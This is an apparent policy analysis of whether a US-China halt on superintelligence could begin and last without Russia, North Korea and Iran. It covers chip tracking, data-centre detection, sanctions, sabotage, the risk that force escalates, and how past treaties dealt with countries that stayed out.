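1. **The leaders stop too late.** If they have already trained a model that can do AI research without people, a state that stole it would have the researchers it lacks. Russia would benefit most, since it has the most chips to run the model and test its ideas. Companies are getting closer to such a model, so this risk grows with every month before a halt.

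2. **Other countries keep publishing.** If strong research continued outside the halt at threefold a year, even 300 chips could be enough to match today's leading models in about four years. North Korea and Iran would gain the most, since they could do the least of this research themselves.

3. **Post-training turns out to be enough.** If a state could get from an existing open-weight model to superintelligence by post-training alone, the large pretraining runs that a halt is best at preventing would no longer be necessary. The progress from GPT-4.5 to o3 suggests that post-training can achieve a lot, but not that it could achieve this much.

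4. **Somebody finds a completely different method.** Scher and colleagues expect that any successful alternative to deep learning, the approach behind today's AI, would probably need far less compute. They acknowledge that their agreement would not be robust to such a discovery. A small team could make it in a country that nobody was watching, and the founders might not find out until the team had used it.

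## Could the signatories detect and stop a holdout?

A shortage of chips would probably keep Russia, North Korea and Iran from building superintelligence for years. If one of them tried anyway, the signatories would probably notice a very large project, but could easily miss one that used only the chips the country already has. Stopping a project would be harder than finding it. The United States could bomb a data centre in Iran, though the war there shows how much harm that can cause, and an attack on Russia or North Korea would risk nuclear war. Cutting off the supply of chips is the only strong measure that could work against all three, and it depends mainly on China.

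### Searching for data centres

AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data centre needs cooling equipment that satellites can see. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews the evidence on how large a data centre must be for outsiders to detect it.

| H100-equivalents | Power use | How easily could outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 megawatts | Difficult to conceal |
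| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Mostly detectable, unless someone hides it deliberately |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Much harder, because many ordinary buildings have similar cooling |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | No distinctive outward sign |

The 10,000-chip limit comes from a single test, in which a program searched satellite images for data centres. The program found every facility above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. They also conclude that nobody could rule out a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government tried to hide it.

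Russia probably has between 4,500 and 10,600 H100-equivalents, so even a project that used all of them might be too small for satellites to find reliably. A project in Iran or North Korea would be far too small. Satellites would be more useful for warning that one of these states had acquired many more chips than anyone thought.

Inspectors could find much smaller sites if a government let them in. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers a secret training run in the United States on 130 clusters of 16 chips each, hidden among about 235,000 possible sites. One random inspection would have a 1 in 1,800 chance of finding a cluster, but about 5,400 inspections, or 2,700 a year for two years, would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

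This is encouraging for monitoring signatories, which would have to admit inspectors. But a holdout would not admit inspectors, and its power companies would not hand over their records.

### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart think that tracking chips would be more reliable than searching for data centres. A cluster of 5,000 H100s uses about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and over 80 percent of data centres' power goes to work other than AI. But fewer than 20 factories make the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that data centres need many other specialised components, so suppliers' records could also reveal a hidden data centre.

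Sales records are better evidence of who bought a chip than of where it is. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. It matched just 15 percent of the total to particular buildings, though it looked only for the largest data centres.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States and China could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. If the world has the equivalent of 40 million H100s, the remaining 1.5 percent would be equivalent to 600,000. A MIRI post on covert projects stresses that nobody knows how many would escape monitoring, but offers a guess of between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents.

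Most of the missing chips would probably be in countries that have many chips today, not in Russia, North Korea or Iran. But even 10,000 missing chips would be about as many as Russia has and more than ten times North Korea's likely stock. The signatories would therefore have to stop a holdout from collecting the chips they had failed to find in their own countries.

### Defectors and spies

A large project needs many people, and any of them might reveal it. The draft treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies would offer asylum and safe travel to whistleblowers and their families. Informants exposed both the Soviet biological weapons programme and Iran's plant at Natanz, but only after years of secret work.

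Intelligence agencies could also watch for researchers who disappear from public life. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. If several of them moved to Moscow or Tehran, former colleagues would probably notice. A project that relied on lesser-known local engineers would attract less attention.

The chance of a leak differs between the three countries. Many Russian AI specialists now live abroad and still have friends and former colleagues at home. Israel's intelligence service has repeatedly penetrated Iran's government. It stole much of Iran's nuclear archive in 2018 and located senior commanders before Israel killed them in 2025. North Korea is the hardest to watch. About 1,000 defectors reached South Korea in 2019, but fewer than 250 a year did over the next five, and few of them would know anything about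 AI.

Small research projects would be hardest to notice. MIRI cites early evidence that researchers developed about two-thirds of recent algorithmic innovations using less computing power than 16 H100 chips provide. A holdout could therefore work on better algorithms for years without a facility that would stand out in satellite images, though it would eventually need more chips to test them at scale.

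MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* expresses confidence that a training run hidden across many small sites would be very unlikely to stay secret. That seems more plausible in a member state than in North Korea. The treaty draft would require members to open a suspected site to inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but non-members would have no obligations to inspectors. The draft encourages but does not require members to spy on dangerous AI work outside the agreement, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that the cost of such spying could put small countries off joining.

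Knowing that a project exists would also not be enough to stop it. Governments have probably watched Iran's nuclear programme more closely than any other, yet inspectors still do not know where in Isfahan its newest enrichment plant is. Diplomats told Reuters they believe it is in a tunnel network there.

### The ladder of responses

Under Article XII of the treaty draft, members could act against any state that is trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it has joined. Except in emergencies, they would start with trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips, or destroy its hardware by military force.

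| Response | Russia | North Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade sanctions | Already heavy; China could add much more | Nearly total on paper; China could cut off fuel | Already heavy; China could buy less oil |
| Asset freezes | The West has already frozen about $300 billion in reserves | Little left to freeze, except stolen cryptocurrency | Little left to freeze |
| Visa bans | Would annoy the elite and might cause more scientists to leave for good | Almost no effect | Would mostly hurt students and scientists |
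| Security Council | Russia would use its veto | Russia would probably use its veto | Russia might use its veto |
| Cyberattacks | Possible, but Russia could retaliate in kind | Difficult, because few networks connect to the outside | Have worked before, for a time |
| Seizing chips in transit | Needs help from Russia's neighbours | Needs help from China and Russia | Needs help from Gulf states |
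| Military force | Risk of nuclear war | Risk of nuclear war | Possible, at high cost |

The draft would require members to assume that any unauthorised training run above the limits is aimed at building superintelligence. If Russia stayed out and one of its banks trained a chatbot with slightly more than 10^24 FLOP, members could treat the bank as a threat to humanity. They probably wouldn't bomb it, but they could argue that the text allowed them to.

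### Is there any pressure left in sanctions?

The MIRI Technical Governance Team calls North Korea and Iran good examples of how the world can deal with states that pursue dangerous technology, citing crippling sanctions against North Korea and repeated sabotage against Iran. But sanctions did not stop North Korea. It had tested one weapon when the Security Council first imposed them in 2006, and it now has dozens. The sanctions did make the programme more expensive, but a similar failure to stop superintelligence could be fatal.

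The coalition behind those sanctions has also broken up. Russia voted for every round between 2006 and 2017. In March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that reported on violations, while China abstained and the other thirteen members of the Security Council voted to keep it. The panel had been investigating reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons. The sanctions are still legally in force, but Russia, which was supposed to enforce them, had become a customer of North Korea.

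The dispute over Iran went further, because Russia and China rejected the sanctions themselves. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered a procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal that restores UN sanctions unless the Council votes to keep them lifted. Russia and China proposed a delay, but only four of the fifteen members supported it. When the sanctions returned in September, Russia and China called the move legally invalid and said they had no duty to comply.

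Russia doesn't always protect Iran. In 2026 it let the UN Security Council condemn Iranian attacks on the Gulf states. But if Russia were a holdout, it would have a strong reason to block a resolution that punished a country for training AI, because the precedent could apply to Russia itself.

China holds almost all of the remaining economic leverage over the three countries. It accounts for more than 90 percent of North Korea's recorded trade and supplies most of its oil. Before the 2026 war, it bought around 90 percent of Iran's crude exports. It is also Russia's largest trading partner, with about a third of the country's trade, and a major source of the electronics that Russian industry can no longer buy from the West.

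China has used this kind of leverage before. After North Korea's missile and nuclear tests in 2017, China backed much tougher UN sanctions, and its recorded imports from North Korea fell by almost 90 percent the next year. Kim Jong Un started meeting foreign leaders in 2018 but kept his nuclear weapons. China eventually relaxed its enforcement, partly because it feared a collapse on its border more than a nuclear-armed North Korea.

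If China had itself given up superintelligence, it might be less forgiving, because it would have sacrificed a lot for the halt and would be in danger if a neighbour broke it. Even so, Beijing would probably prefer to start by withholding chips, which would do China little harm, before withholding fuel from North Korea or ending its purchases of Russian oil.

Lifting existing sanctions may be a stronger incentive than adding new ones, because Russia, North Korea and Iran are all heavily sanctioned and could each gain a great deal from relief. The United States would have to decide whether stopping AI mattered more than the reasons it had imposed the sanctions, such as the invasion of Ukraine.

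### Cyberattacks

The best-known precedent for trying to stop a project by sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built. It destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in Iran around 2010, but Iran replaced them and later ran many more. The United States reportedly tried a similar attack on North Korea at about the same time but could not reach the machines it targeted.

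An attack on AI chips might do more lasting damage, because Iran would have to smuggle in new ones. An attacker could also secretly sabotage a training run so that it produced a bad model. Training runs often fail without sabotage, so the developers might waste months looking for their own error. But if the attack destroyed no chips, a determined government could start again.

### Iran as a precedent for force

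*If Anyone Builds It* cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as evidence that governments already enforce limits on dangerous technology by force. The book accepts limited military action, or even war if the other side escalated, to save humanity from superintelligence. Since then, the evidence on how well such enforcement works has become much less favourable.

American and Israeli strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated early on that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years.

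The strikes also left outsiders knowing much less. Inspectors had regularly measured Iran's highly enriched uranium, but in the year and a half since the strikes they have been unable to confirm where it is. Murphy reports that in the quarter before the IAEA's November 2026 meeting, they inspected only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. Attackers who struck a data centre might likewise destroy most of its chips but lose track of the rest and of the model trained there.

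The war that began on 28 February 2026 was far larger. American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him. Iran fired missiles at American allies and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, causing the largest disruption to oil supplies on record. Two ceasefires and a June memorandum did not bring a lasting peace. By November the Pentagon had estimated American military spending on the war at $48.3 billion, and the Republicans had lost control of Congress in an election where the war was a major issue.

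After more than five months of this, officials and experts thought the war might have slowed Iran's nuclear programme but had not stopped it (Jakes, 2026, *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran’s Nuclear Program. Here’s Where That Stands*). Iran appeared to have kept its stockpile of near-weapons-grade uranium and could process it for bombs in a few weeks. "The capability is largely still there", said Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations.

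The bombing also did not make Iran's government more willing to compromise. US intelligence concluded in July that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position (Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026)). By September, American analysts thought Tehran had a better sense of the limits of US pressure and of its own leverage in the Strait of Hormuz, according to Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026).

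The war may even have strengthened Iran's desire for a bomb, according to a New York Times report summarised in Raw Story's *Trump just turbocharged Iran's nuclear ambitions in a big way* (2026). In November Iran raised the possibility of enriching uranium to weapons grade (Stephen N R, *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb while inspectors are kept out?*). Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike another site, known as Pickaxe Mountain (Al-Monitor, *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?*, 2026).

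Force might work better against AI than it has against uranium enrichment. Chips are fragile, need steady power and cooling, and would be almost impossible for Iran to replace if China joined the halt. Iran has decades of nuclear experience but no comparable record in frontier AI. An attacker who found the main cluster could set a project back by years, unless Iran had already moved the chips underground. But the war shows that a state without nuclear weapons can still do its attackers serious harm, and that a strike meant to be limited may be followed by others.

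### Nuclear weapons as a shield

Russia and North Korea could respond to an attack with nuclear weapons. Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in 2024, permits their use against a conventional attack that critically threatens its sovereignty. A 2022 North Korean law permits their use even if an attack on the leadership or on important strategic sites merely seems imminent. North Korea would struggle to tell an American missile heading for a data centre near Pyongyang from one heading for a command bunker.

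North Korea was hard to attack even before it had the bomb. In 1994 the United States considered striking the reactor at Yongbyon but held back, largely because North Korean artillery could have killed huge numbers of people in Seoul. North Korea now has nuclear missiles that may be able to reach American cities, which makes an attack much less likely.

Russia's nuclear weapons don't fully protect its data centres from attack. Ukrainian drones destroyed nuclear-capable bombers in 2025 and hit Yandex's data centres in October 2026, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons either time. This suggests that Russia would not start a nuclear war over the loss of some data centres, even if its doctrine permitted it.

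An American strike would be more dangerous than a Ukrainian one, because Russia could mistake it for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. Ukraine was also already at war and had less to lose. The signatories could hardly count on Russia showing them the restraint it showed Ukraine. They might be tempted to help Ukraine hit Russian data centres, but that would make them parties to the war and destroy any chance of Russia joining the halt.

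If Iran is the only holdout the signatories can bomb, Russia and North Korea have less to fear from refusing to join, and Iran has one more reason to build a nuclear weapon before anything else.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think that the threat of sabotage could restrain states without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Their argument has four steps:

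1. A state that races to build superintelligence endangers its rivals, whether it keeps control of the system or loses it.
2. Those rivals would rather sabotage the project than wait for it to finish.
3. Sabotage is much easier than protecting a huge data centre against it.
4. A state that expects sabotage therefore has little reason to race.

Sabotage would start with spying and hidden interference in training. It could escalate to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres or their power plants, and finally to threats against other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on what these steps mean, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want data centres far from cities, and inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

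The proposal concerns great powers, mainly the United States and China. Hendrycks and colleagues group "small pariah states" with terrorists and would deny them chips, because they think deterrence works only on rational governments. North Korea and Iran would presumably count as pariah states. Russia fits better among the states that deter one another.

One objection is that nobody would know when to act. A laboratory's progress towards superintelligence is gradual and less obvious than a missile launch, and AI that improved itself might complete the final steps too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. A halt could make the decision to act easier by replacing a vague idea of which projects are dangerous with a fixed limit, such as 10^24 FLOP.

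Another objection is that a state could protect its project by building underground. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that this would take three to five times as long as normal construction and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. But they are describing the world's largest data centres, and they acknowledge that smaller underground sites are easier to cool, so their reply is much weaker for a Russian project with 10,000 chips. Building underground would not fully protect a project, though. American bombs badly damaged Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, which is inside a mountain.

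Sabotage could also lead to the war it was meant to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that cyberattacks would make missile strikes unnecessary, partly because cyberattacks can leave few signs of intrusion. But a government that blames its failed training run on a software bug has not learned that its rivals will stop it, so it may try again.

### Russia as the saboteur

Russia could carry out sabotage as well as suffer it. If the United States or China secretly resumed work on superintelligence, Russia would have reason to fear for its nuclear deterrent and little hope of catching up. It would also have the skills to interfere. In 2017 its military hackers released NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage.

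This might make the halt more stable, because Washington and Beijing would each know that a secret project could provoke Russia as well as the other founder. Russia could have this deterrent effect without signing anything. But if it stayed outside the agreement, it would not see the inspectors' reports. It might attack a permitted data centre because it thought the founders were cheating, or claim they were cheating as an excuse to damage a Western company.

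Membership would not remove that risk. Article XII lets any member act on "credible evidence" without asking the council first. If Russia joined, it could claim to have found a forbidden project in Ukraine and bomb the site in the treaty's name. The draft bases the right to use force on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which Putin also cited when he invaded Ukraine in 2022.

### Could enforcement start a war?

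MIRI expects leaders who understood the danger to demand that other countries accept monitoring, and to threaten to do almost anything to stop those that refuse, including destroying their AI infrastructure. Its post describes the result as "verification at gunpoint". But such an ultimatum to a nuclear state could cause a catastrophe sooner than the AI project would.

A simple calculation shows when an attack would reduce the total danger. Let s be the chance that the project would otherwise produce a superintelligence that causes a catastrophe, r the share of that chance that an attack removes, and w the chance that the attack starts a nuclear war. If the AI catastrophe would be K times as bad as the war, attacking reduces the expected harm only when

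s × r × K > w

Suppose a North Korean project has a 0.1 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and an attack would halve that chance but carry a 5 percent risk of nuclear war. The attack would make sense only if the AI catastrophe were more than 100 times as bad as the war. If an attack halved a Russian project's 20 percent chance of catastrophe and carried a 10 percent risk of war, the catastrophe would only have to be worse than the war. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a weak project in a nuclear-armed state is a poor target.

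The commentary on the treaty draft calls the creation of a superintelligence "comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange", which suggests a K of about 1. The MIRI Technical Governance Team considers creating one worse than nuclear war. Someone who compares human extinction with a war that leaves survivors might set K far higher, and could then justify attacking even the North Korean project. This is a reason to be wary of leaders who are certain about the danger from AI but have only a rough idea of s.

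The draft contains several safeguards against misuse of force:

- Attacks must be a last resort, necessary and proportionate, and must spare civilians where practical.
- Members may not use them to seize territory or resources, or to overthrow a government.
- The attacker must state publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and must stop when the threat has gone.
- The council reviews every attack afterwards and can call for sanctions if it was unjustified.

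The 2026 war shows how these rules could fail. Its stated aims included regime change as well as stopping a bomb, and later reopening the Strait of Hormuz. Article XII would have forbidden an attack aimed at regime change, but governments at war often change their goals, and a review after the bombing would come too late for the victims. The draft also does not bar the attacker from voting in that review.

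Members would also promise not to retaliate against a justified attack or treat it as a provocation. This could help if inspectors found a secret project inside a signatory whose government wanted to avoid a war. It would not restrain a holdout, which would have made no such promise.

Requiring the council to approve attacks in advance would be a stronger safeguard. It would prevent one government from starting a war based only on its own intelligence, which could be wrong, as it was when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that did not exist. But Russia or China might delay a vote while a project finished. If the holdout had a few thousand chips, its training runs would take months or years, so the signatories could usually wait for the vote.

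## Does a halt need their signatures to begin or to last?

The United States and China could start a halt without Russia, North Korea or Iran, and it could probably last for some years without North Korea and Iran. Going without Russia would be riskier. Even a state with no hope of building superintelligence can weaken a halt from outside, so all three signatures would be worth making concessions to get.

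Arguments about holdouts often run together three claims:

- A halt can begin without these states.
- A halt can last without them.
- Their joining would make no difference.

A halt can begin without Russia, North Korea or Iran because the United States and China can stop their own companies without anyone's permission. But either could delay the halt by refusing to sign until another country does. In 2020 the Trump administration insisted that China join the talks on what would follow New START. China refused because its arsenal was much smaller, and the treaty survived only because the next administration extended it without China. If an American president refused to stop AI development until Russia did, Putin could hold up a deal between the United States and China.

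### Is one holdout enough to ruin a halt?

Some supporters of a moratorium think these three countries can be dealt with later. None of them makes advanced AI chips or is close to the leading developers, so they could hardly catch up if chip makers and cloud companies monitored their customers. They would also have less reason to try, because no rival would be gaining a strategic advantage. These supporters accept that a moratorium elsewhere only postpones the problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate, describes a similar approach of ending chip sales to governments that stay out and using the diplomatic pressure that supports other treaties.

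This argument has weakened since then, because better methods have made a small stock of chips more useful. The founders should still deal first with the countries that could do the most.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI write that an effective halt "must extend to all countries", while the MIRI Technical Governance Team writes that partial adoption is "not a deal-breaker". The two statements are compatible if a halt can cover a state that hasn't signed it. Scher and colleagues expect a strong coalition to bring other potential developers into the agreement or suppress their work. The MIRI team wants at least as much participation as the NPT, which has 191 members, and concedes that a pause without global coverage cannot remove the risk completely.

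In a scenario on the website of If Anyone Builds It, an alliance that includes Russia confronts a reckless leader. Russia's position would matter a great deal to North Korea. Kim Jong Un would lose his main military ally if Russia joined in a threat against his country, but he might expect protection if Russia opposed the threat.

Some critics think controlling every holdout would take far more than a treaty. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Draconian measures can increase the risk* points out that nuclear controls failed to stop North Korea, and concludes that controlling AI would require a world government able to suppress any opposition. Other critics expect hostility between countries inside and outside a pause, with members tempted to attack outsiders before the outsiders' research got too far, and cheaper hardware making enforcement harder every year.

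MIRI agrees that one reckless project could undo every member's sacrifice. But the project would have to succeed, and North Korea's bomb is a poor guide to whether it could, because North Korea made its own nuclear material but cannot make advanced chips. The critics' point about time is harder to answer, because during a halt meant to last for decades, chips would keep leaking and methods would make at least some progress.

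How long a halt could last without a given state therefore depends largely on how many chips that state has. *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026) concludes that a pause is probably enforceable as long as a dangerous training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents and nobody is hiding chips. Russia may have about that many, but North Korea and Iran would become dangerous only if the requirement fell a lot or they obtained many more chips.

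The founders could also plan around how quickly a holdout could build dangerous AI. *AI breakout time*, a LessWrong post from shortly before the September 2026 summit, takes as its model the 2015 nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. By that standard, the founders could tolerate Russia's absence as long as Russia would need much longer to build a dangerous system than they would need to notice and respond. They would need a wide margin, because nobody can estimate Russia's breakout time to within a few years.

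### How could a weak state still do harm?

A halt would put some of the world's best-paid researchers out of work, and a holdout could hire them. In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, Russian officials stopped dozens of missile specialists at a Moscow airport as they were leaving for North Korea. Scher and colleagues mention the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 helped keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes funding similar placements for AI developers. Member countries would also forbid their citizens to fund, teach or assist banned research anywhere, and researchers who moved abroad to do it would risk arrest.

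Few researchers would move to North Korea, or to Iran after two wars. Russia might attract some of the Russian researchers who left after 2022, especially if a halt ended their jobs abroad.

Companies outside the halt could also undercut companies in member countries, because they would not have to pay for safety and monitoring. The MIRI team fears that the companies losing business would lobby their governments against joining, and suggests that members ban imports of AI services from non-members. Russian AI companies sell mostly at home, so this is a bigger worry with a rich non-member such as the United Arab Emirates.

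A holdout could also shelter another country's secret project. The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having tanks and military aircraft. In the 1920s and early 1930s Germany secretly trained crews for both in the Soviet Union, which had not signed the treaty. A founding member of a halt could likewise send researchers and a copy of a model to a friendly holdout. Washington would suspect China first, because China has ties with all three countries. Chips would be harder to send than people, because MIRI's draft requires 14 days' notice and official approval before a member moves chips. But Washington could not easily prove that no such project existed, and the suspicion alone might damage the halt.

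Even harmless holdouts cost money, because the members have to keep checking that they are harmless. The MIRI team fears that the expense would put off small countries, and it would be heaviest at the start, when few members share it. MIRI's draft would help by having the members of the coalition's council pay its regular budget. Russia, North Korea and Iran might add less to the cost than other absentees, since American intelligence agencies already watch all three closely.

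A holdout can also give a member a reason, or an excuse, to leave. When the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, President George W. Bush said the treaty prevented Americans from defending themselves against terrorists and "rogue states". US officials usually cited North Korea and Iran as examples of such states, and neither had ever been a party to the treaty. When Trump announced in 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, he complained about China's missiles as well as Russia's violations, although China had never joined. MIRI's draft lets a member withdraw if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. A government that wanted to resume AI development could cite a Russian project even if it had little chance of success.

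Finally, Russia could block action at the United Nations. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that members report suspected violations to the Security Council, where Russia could veto any binding response. The founders could still impose their own sanctions, but a Council resolution can oblige every UN member to comply, and without one the founders would have to persuade countries such as Kazakhstan individually. North Korea and Iran have no veto, so Russia's signature matters far more here than theirs.

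### What could the founders offer, and at what cost?

The obvious reward for joining is access to computing power. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, officials would normally approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to non-members. Members could also use the coalition's own clusters for socially beneficial work. Buying 10,000 H100s might double Russia's stock and would cost about $310 million at 2025 prices.

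The greater drawback is that a hostile government could misuse the chips. Existing AI can help write malware and guide drones, and a halt on training would not forbid either use. The founders could keep the chips in their own data centres and cut off anyone who misused them, but Putin has said he does not want Russia to depend on technology that someone else can switch off. Chips on Russian soil would suit him better but would be harder to recover. MIRI's draft requires a departing member to hand over or disable its large clusters within twelve months, but a government that expelled the inspectors could keep its clusters.

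Sanctions relief would be worth more than chips to all three countries, but the founders could not deliver all of it. Most of Russia's frozen reserves are in Europe. The Security Council would have to vote to lift the UN sanctions on North Korea, and Congress has written some American sanctions into law. Relief for Russia would also reward its invasion of Ukraine unless the relief was part of a peace settlement. Suspending sanctions instead of abolishing them would let the founders restore them after a violation.

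The most attractive offer to Russia might be a seat on the governing council, though Britain, France and India would probably ask for seats too. A Russian seat could also weaken the halt in an emergency. MIRI's draft lets the head of the technical body lower the training limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the whole council approves it. If a discovery suddenly made small training runs dangerous, Russia could restore the old limits by withholding its vote. To prevent this, the founders could give Russia a vote on inspections and budgets but no veto over emergency limits.

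Lighter inspections might also help win Russia over. The draft allows more automated monitoring and less physical access by foreigners to sensitive sites. The sites most likely to qualify are military data centres, which are also where a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project. Other members might also object that Russia was getting special treatment.

Iran would need protection for any site it disclosed. India and Pakistan set a precedent in 1988, when they promised not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. They have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992, and there is no good evidence that either has attacked a listed site, even during their conflicts in 1999 and 2025. But both have nuclear weapons, so fear of retaliation may have protected the sites more than the promise did. A similar agreement for Iran's data centres would need the consent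 of both Israel and the United States. Iran might also move military computing into the protected buildings.

North Korea has less use for another promise not to attack it. In 2005 the United States said it had no intention of attacking or invading, but North Korea tested a nuclear bomb the next year. Kim said in September 2025 that he could talk to the United States if it stopped demanding that he give up his nuclear weapons. An agreement on AI alone could meet that condition, but South Korea and Japan might see it as acceptance of a nuclear-armed North Korea and reconsider whether to build their own bombs.

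The formal inspection requirements for North Korea could be light. If it declared that it had no cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, inspectors would have no declared site to monitor. It would still have to admit challenge inspections, but members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have been able to request similar inspections since 1997 and have never done so. North Korea could therefore sign without accepting much scrutiny, and its signature would be little evidence that it was complying. If inspectors saw only what officials chose to show them, their visits might even make other governments too confident.

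China could push all three towards joining, particularly North Korea. Doing so would use up some of Beijing's influence, and it would probably want concessions from Washington in return, perhaps on chips or Taiwan. Chinese pressure on North Korea would be less effective if Russia replaced the oil and trade that China cut off, so it would make sense for the founders to win Russia's agreement first.

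Any special deal would show other countries that they could gain by refusing to join. If North Korea got sanctions relief for signing, governments that had been ready to sign for nothing might decide to wait for an offer. The founders could limit this by publishing the same terms for all countries with similar incomes and needs, and setting a deadline for the best terms. But sanctions relief and promises not to attack don't fit a standard formula, so it would be hard to avoid rewarding some past defiance.

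### Treaties that start without everyone

Many treaties take effect only after reaching a minimum level of participation, so that early members aren't bound by limits while their main rivals remain unrestricted. The treaty may start without the countries that matter if the minimum is too low, but too high a minimum lets a reluctant government delay it or demand something in return for joining.

| Treaty | Condition for taking effect | What happened |
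|---|---|---|
| NPT (1968) | Ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states | Took effect in 1970; China and France, both nuclear powers, joined in 1992 |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | At least 11 ratifications, covering two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it limits | Took effect in 1989; every UN member had joined by 2009 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | Ratification by 44 named states | Has never taken effect |
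| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | 55 ratifications, including industrial countries with 55 percent of that group's emissions | Took effect in 2005, after Russia ratified |
| Miotti's draft (2023) | Any two ratifications | n/a |

The nuclear test-ban treaty shows the risk of making a halt wait for all three states. North Korea has never signed it, Iran has never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty is still not in force, though these three are not the only obstacle, since the United States and China haven't ratified it either. Its monitoring stations began operating anyway and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Monitoring for a halt could likewise start before its legal terms took effect.

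Russia has benefited from this kind of condition before. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty could not take effect without Russia's ratification. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and Putin said the same day that Russia would speed up ratification.

Miotti avoids this problem by requiring only two ratifications, but two countries such as Monaco and Fiji could then bring the treaty into force without affecting any leading AI company. His text also doesn't ban selling chips to non-members. The draft by Scher and colleagues has no participation condition, but it would make little sense without its two founders.

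A halt's entry into force would be better tied to its signatories' share of computing power than to their number. The United States and China have received about 82 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022, so a threshold of 80 percent would let them start alone. Russia, North Korea and Iran together probably have less than 0.1 percent, so they could not block even a threshold of 99 percent. The halt could also require the participation of places that make chips and chipmaking equipment, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, since these could supply a holdout.

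A government could also accept the rules without signing the agreement. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it says it follows the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for Taiwan under a halt. Russia could do the same if it were willing to limit its training runs but not to sign an agreement run by Washington and Beijing.

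### How the Montreal Protocol dealt with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol limits CFCs and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members had a year to stop importing these chemicals from non-members. They later stopped exporting the chemicals to non-members and stopped importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid these bans by proving that it obeyed the limits. A country that stayed out to keep making CFCs would therefore lose most of its customers.

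Trade bans alone did not win over the largest developing countries. The treaty gave countries that used little of the chemicals ten extra years to comply, but China and India still refused to join without financial help. In 1990 members agreed to set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The Soviet Union, Iran and North Korea all joined the Montreal Protocol. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. The other members kept it in the treaty but restricted its exports, and foreign donors helped pay to close its CFC factories, which stopped production in 2000. Combining export restrictions with funding is a good model for handling a Russian violation of a superintelligence ban that does little immediate harm. UN sanctions later held up equipment that North Korea needed to meet the treaty's newer limits,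 which is a warning about conflicting policies.

MIRI's trade rules would go further than Montreal's. Members would need authorisation to sell non-members any chip made with 28-nanometre or newer technology, including chips that have nothing to do with AI. Russian factories can't mass-produce chips that advanced, so the rule could affect much of the electronics that Russia buys from China. The draft does not settle whether the rule would cover chips inside finished goods such as phones and cars. If it did, it would put heavy pressure on Russia, but it would also hurt ordinary Russians and Chinese exporters, and Beijing might refuse to enforce it.

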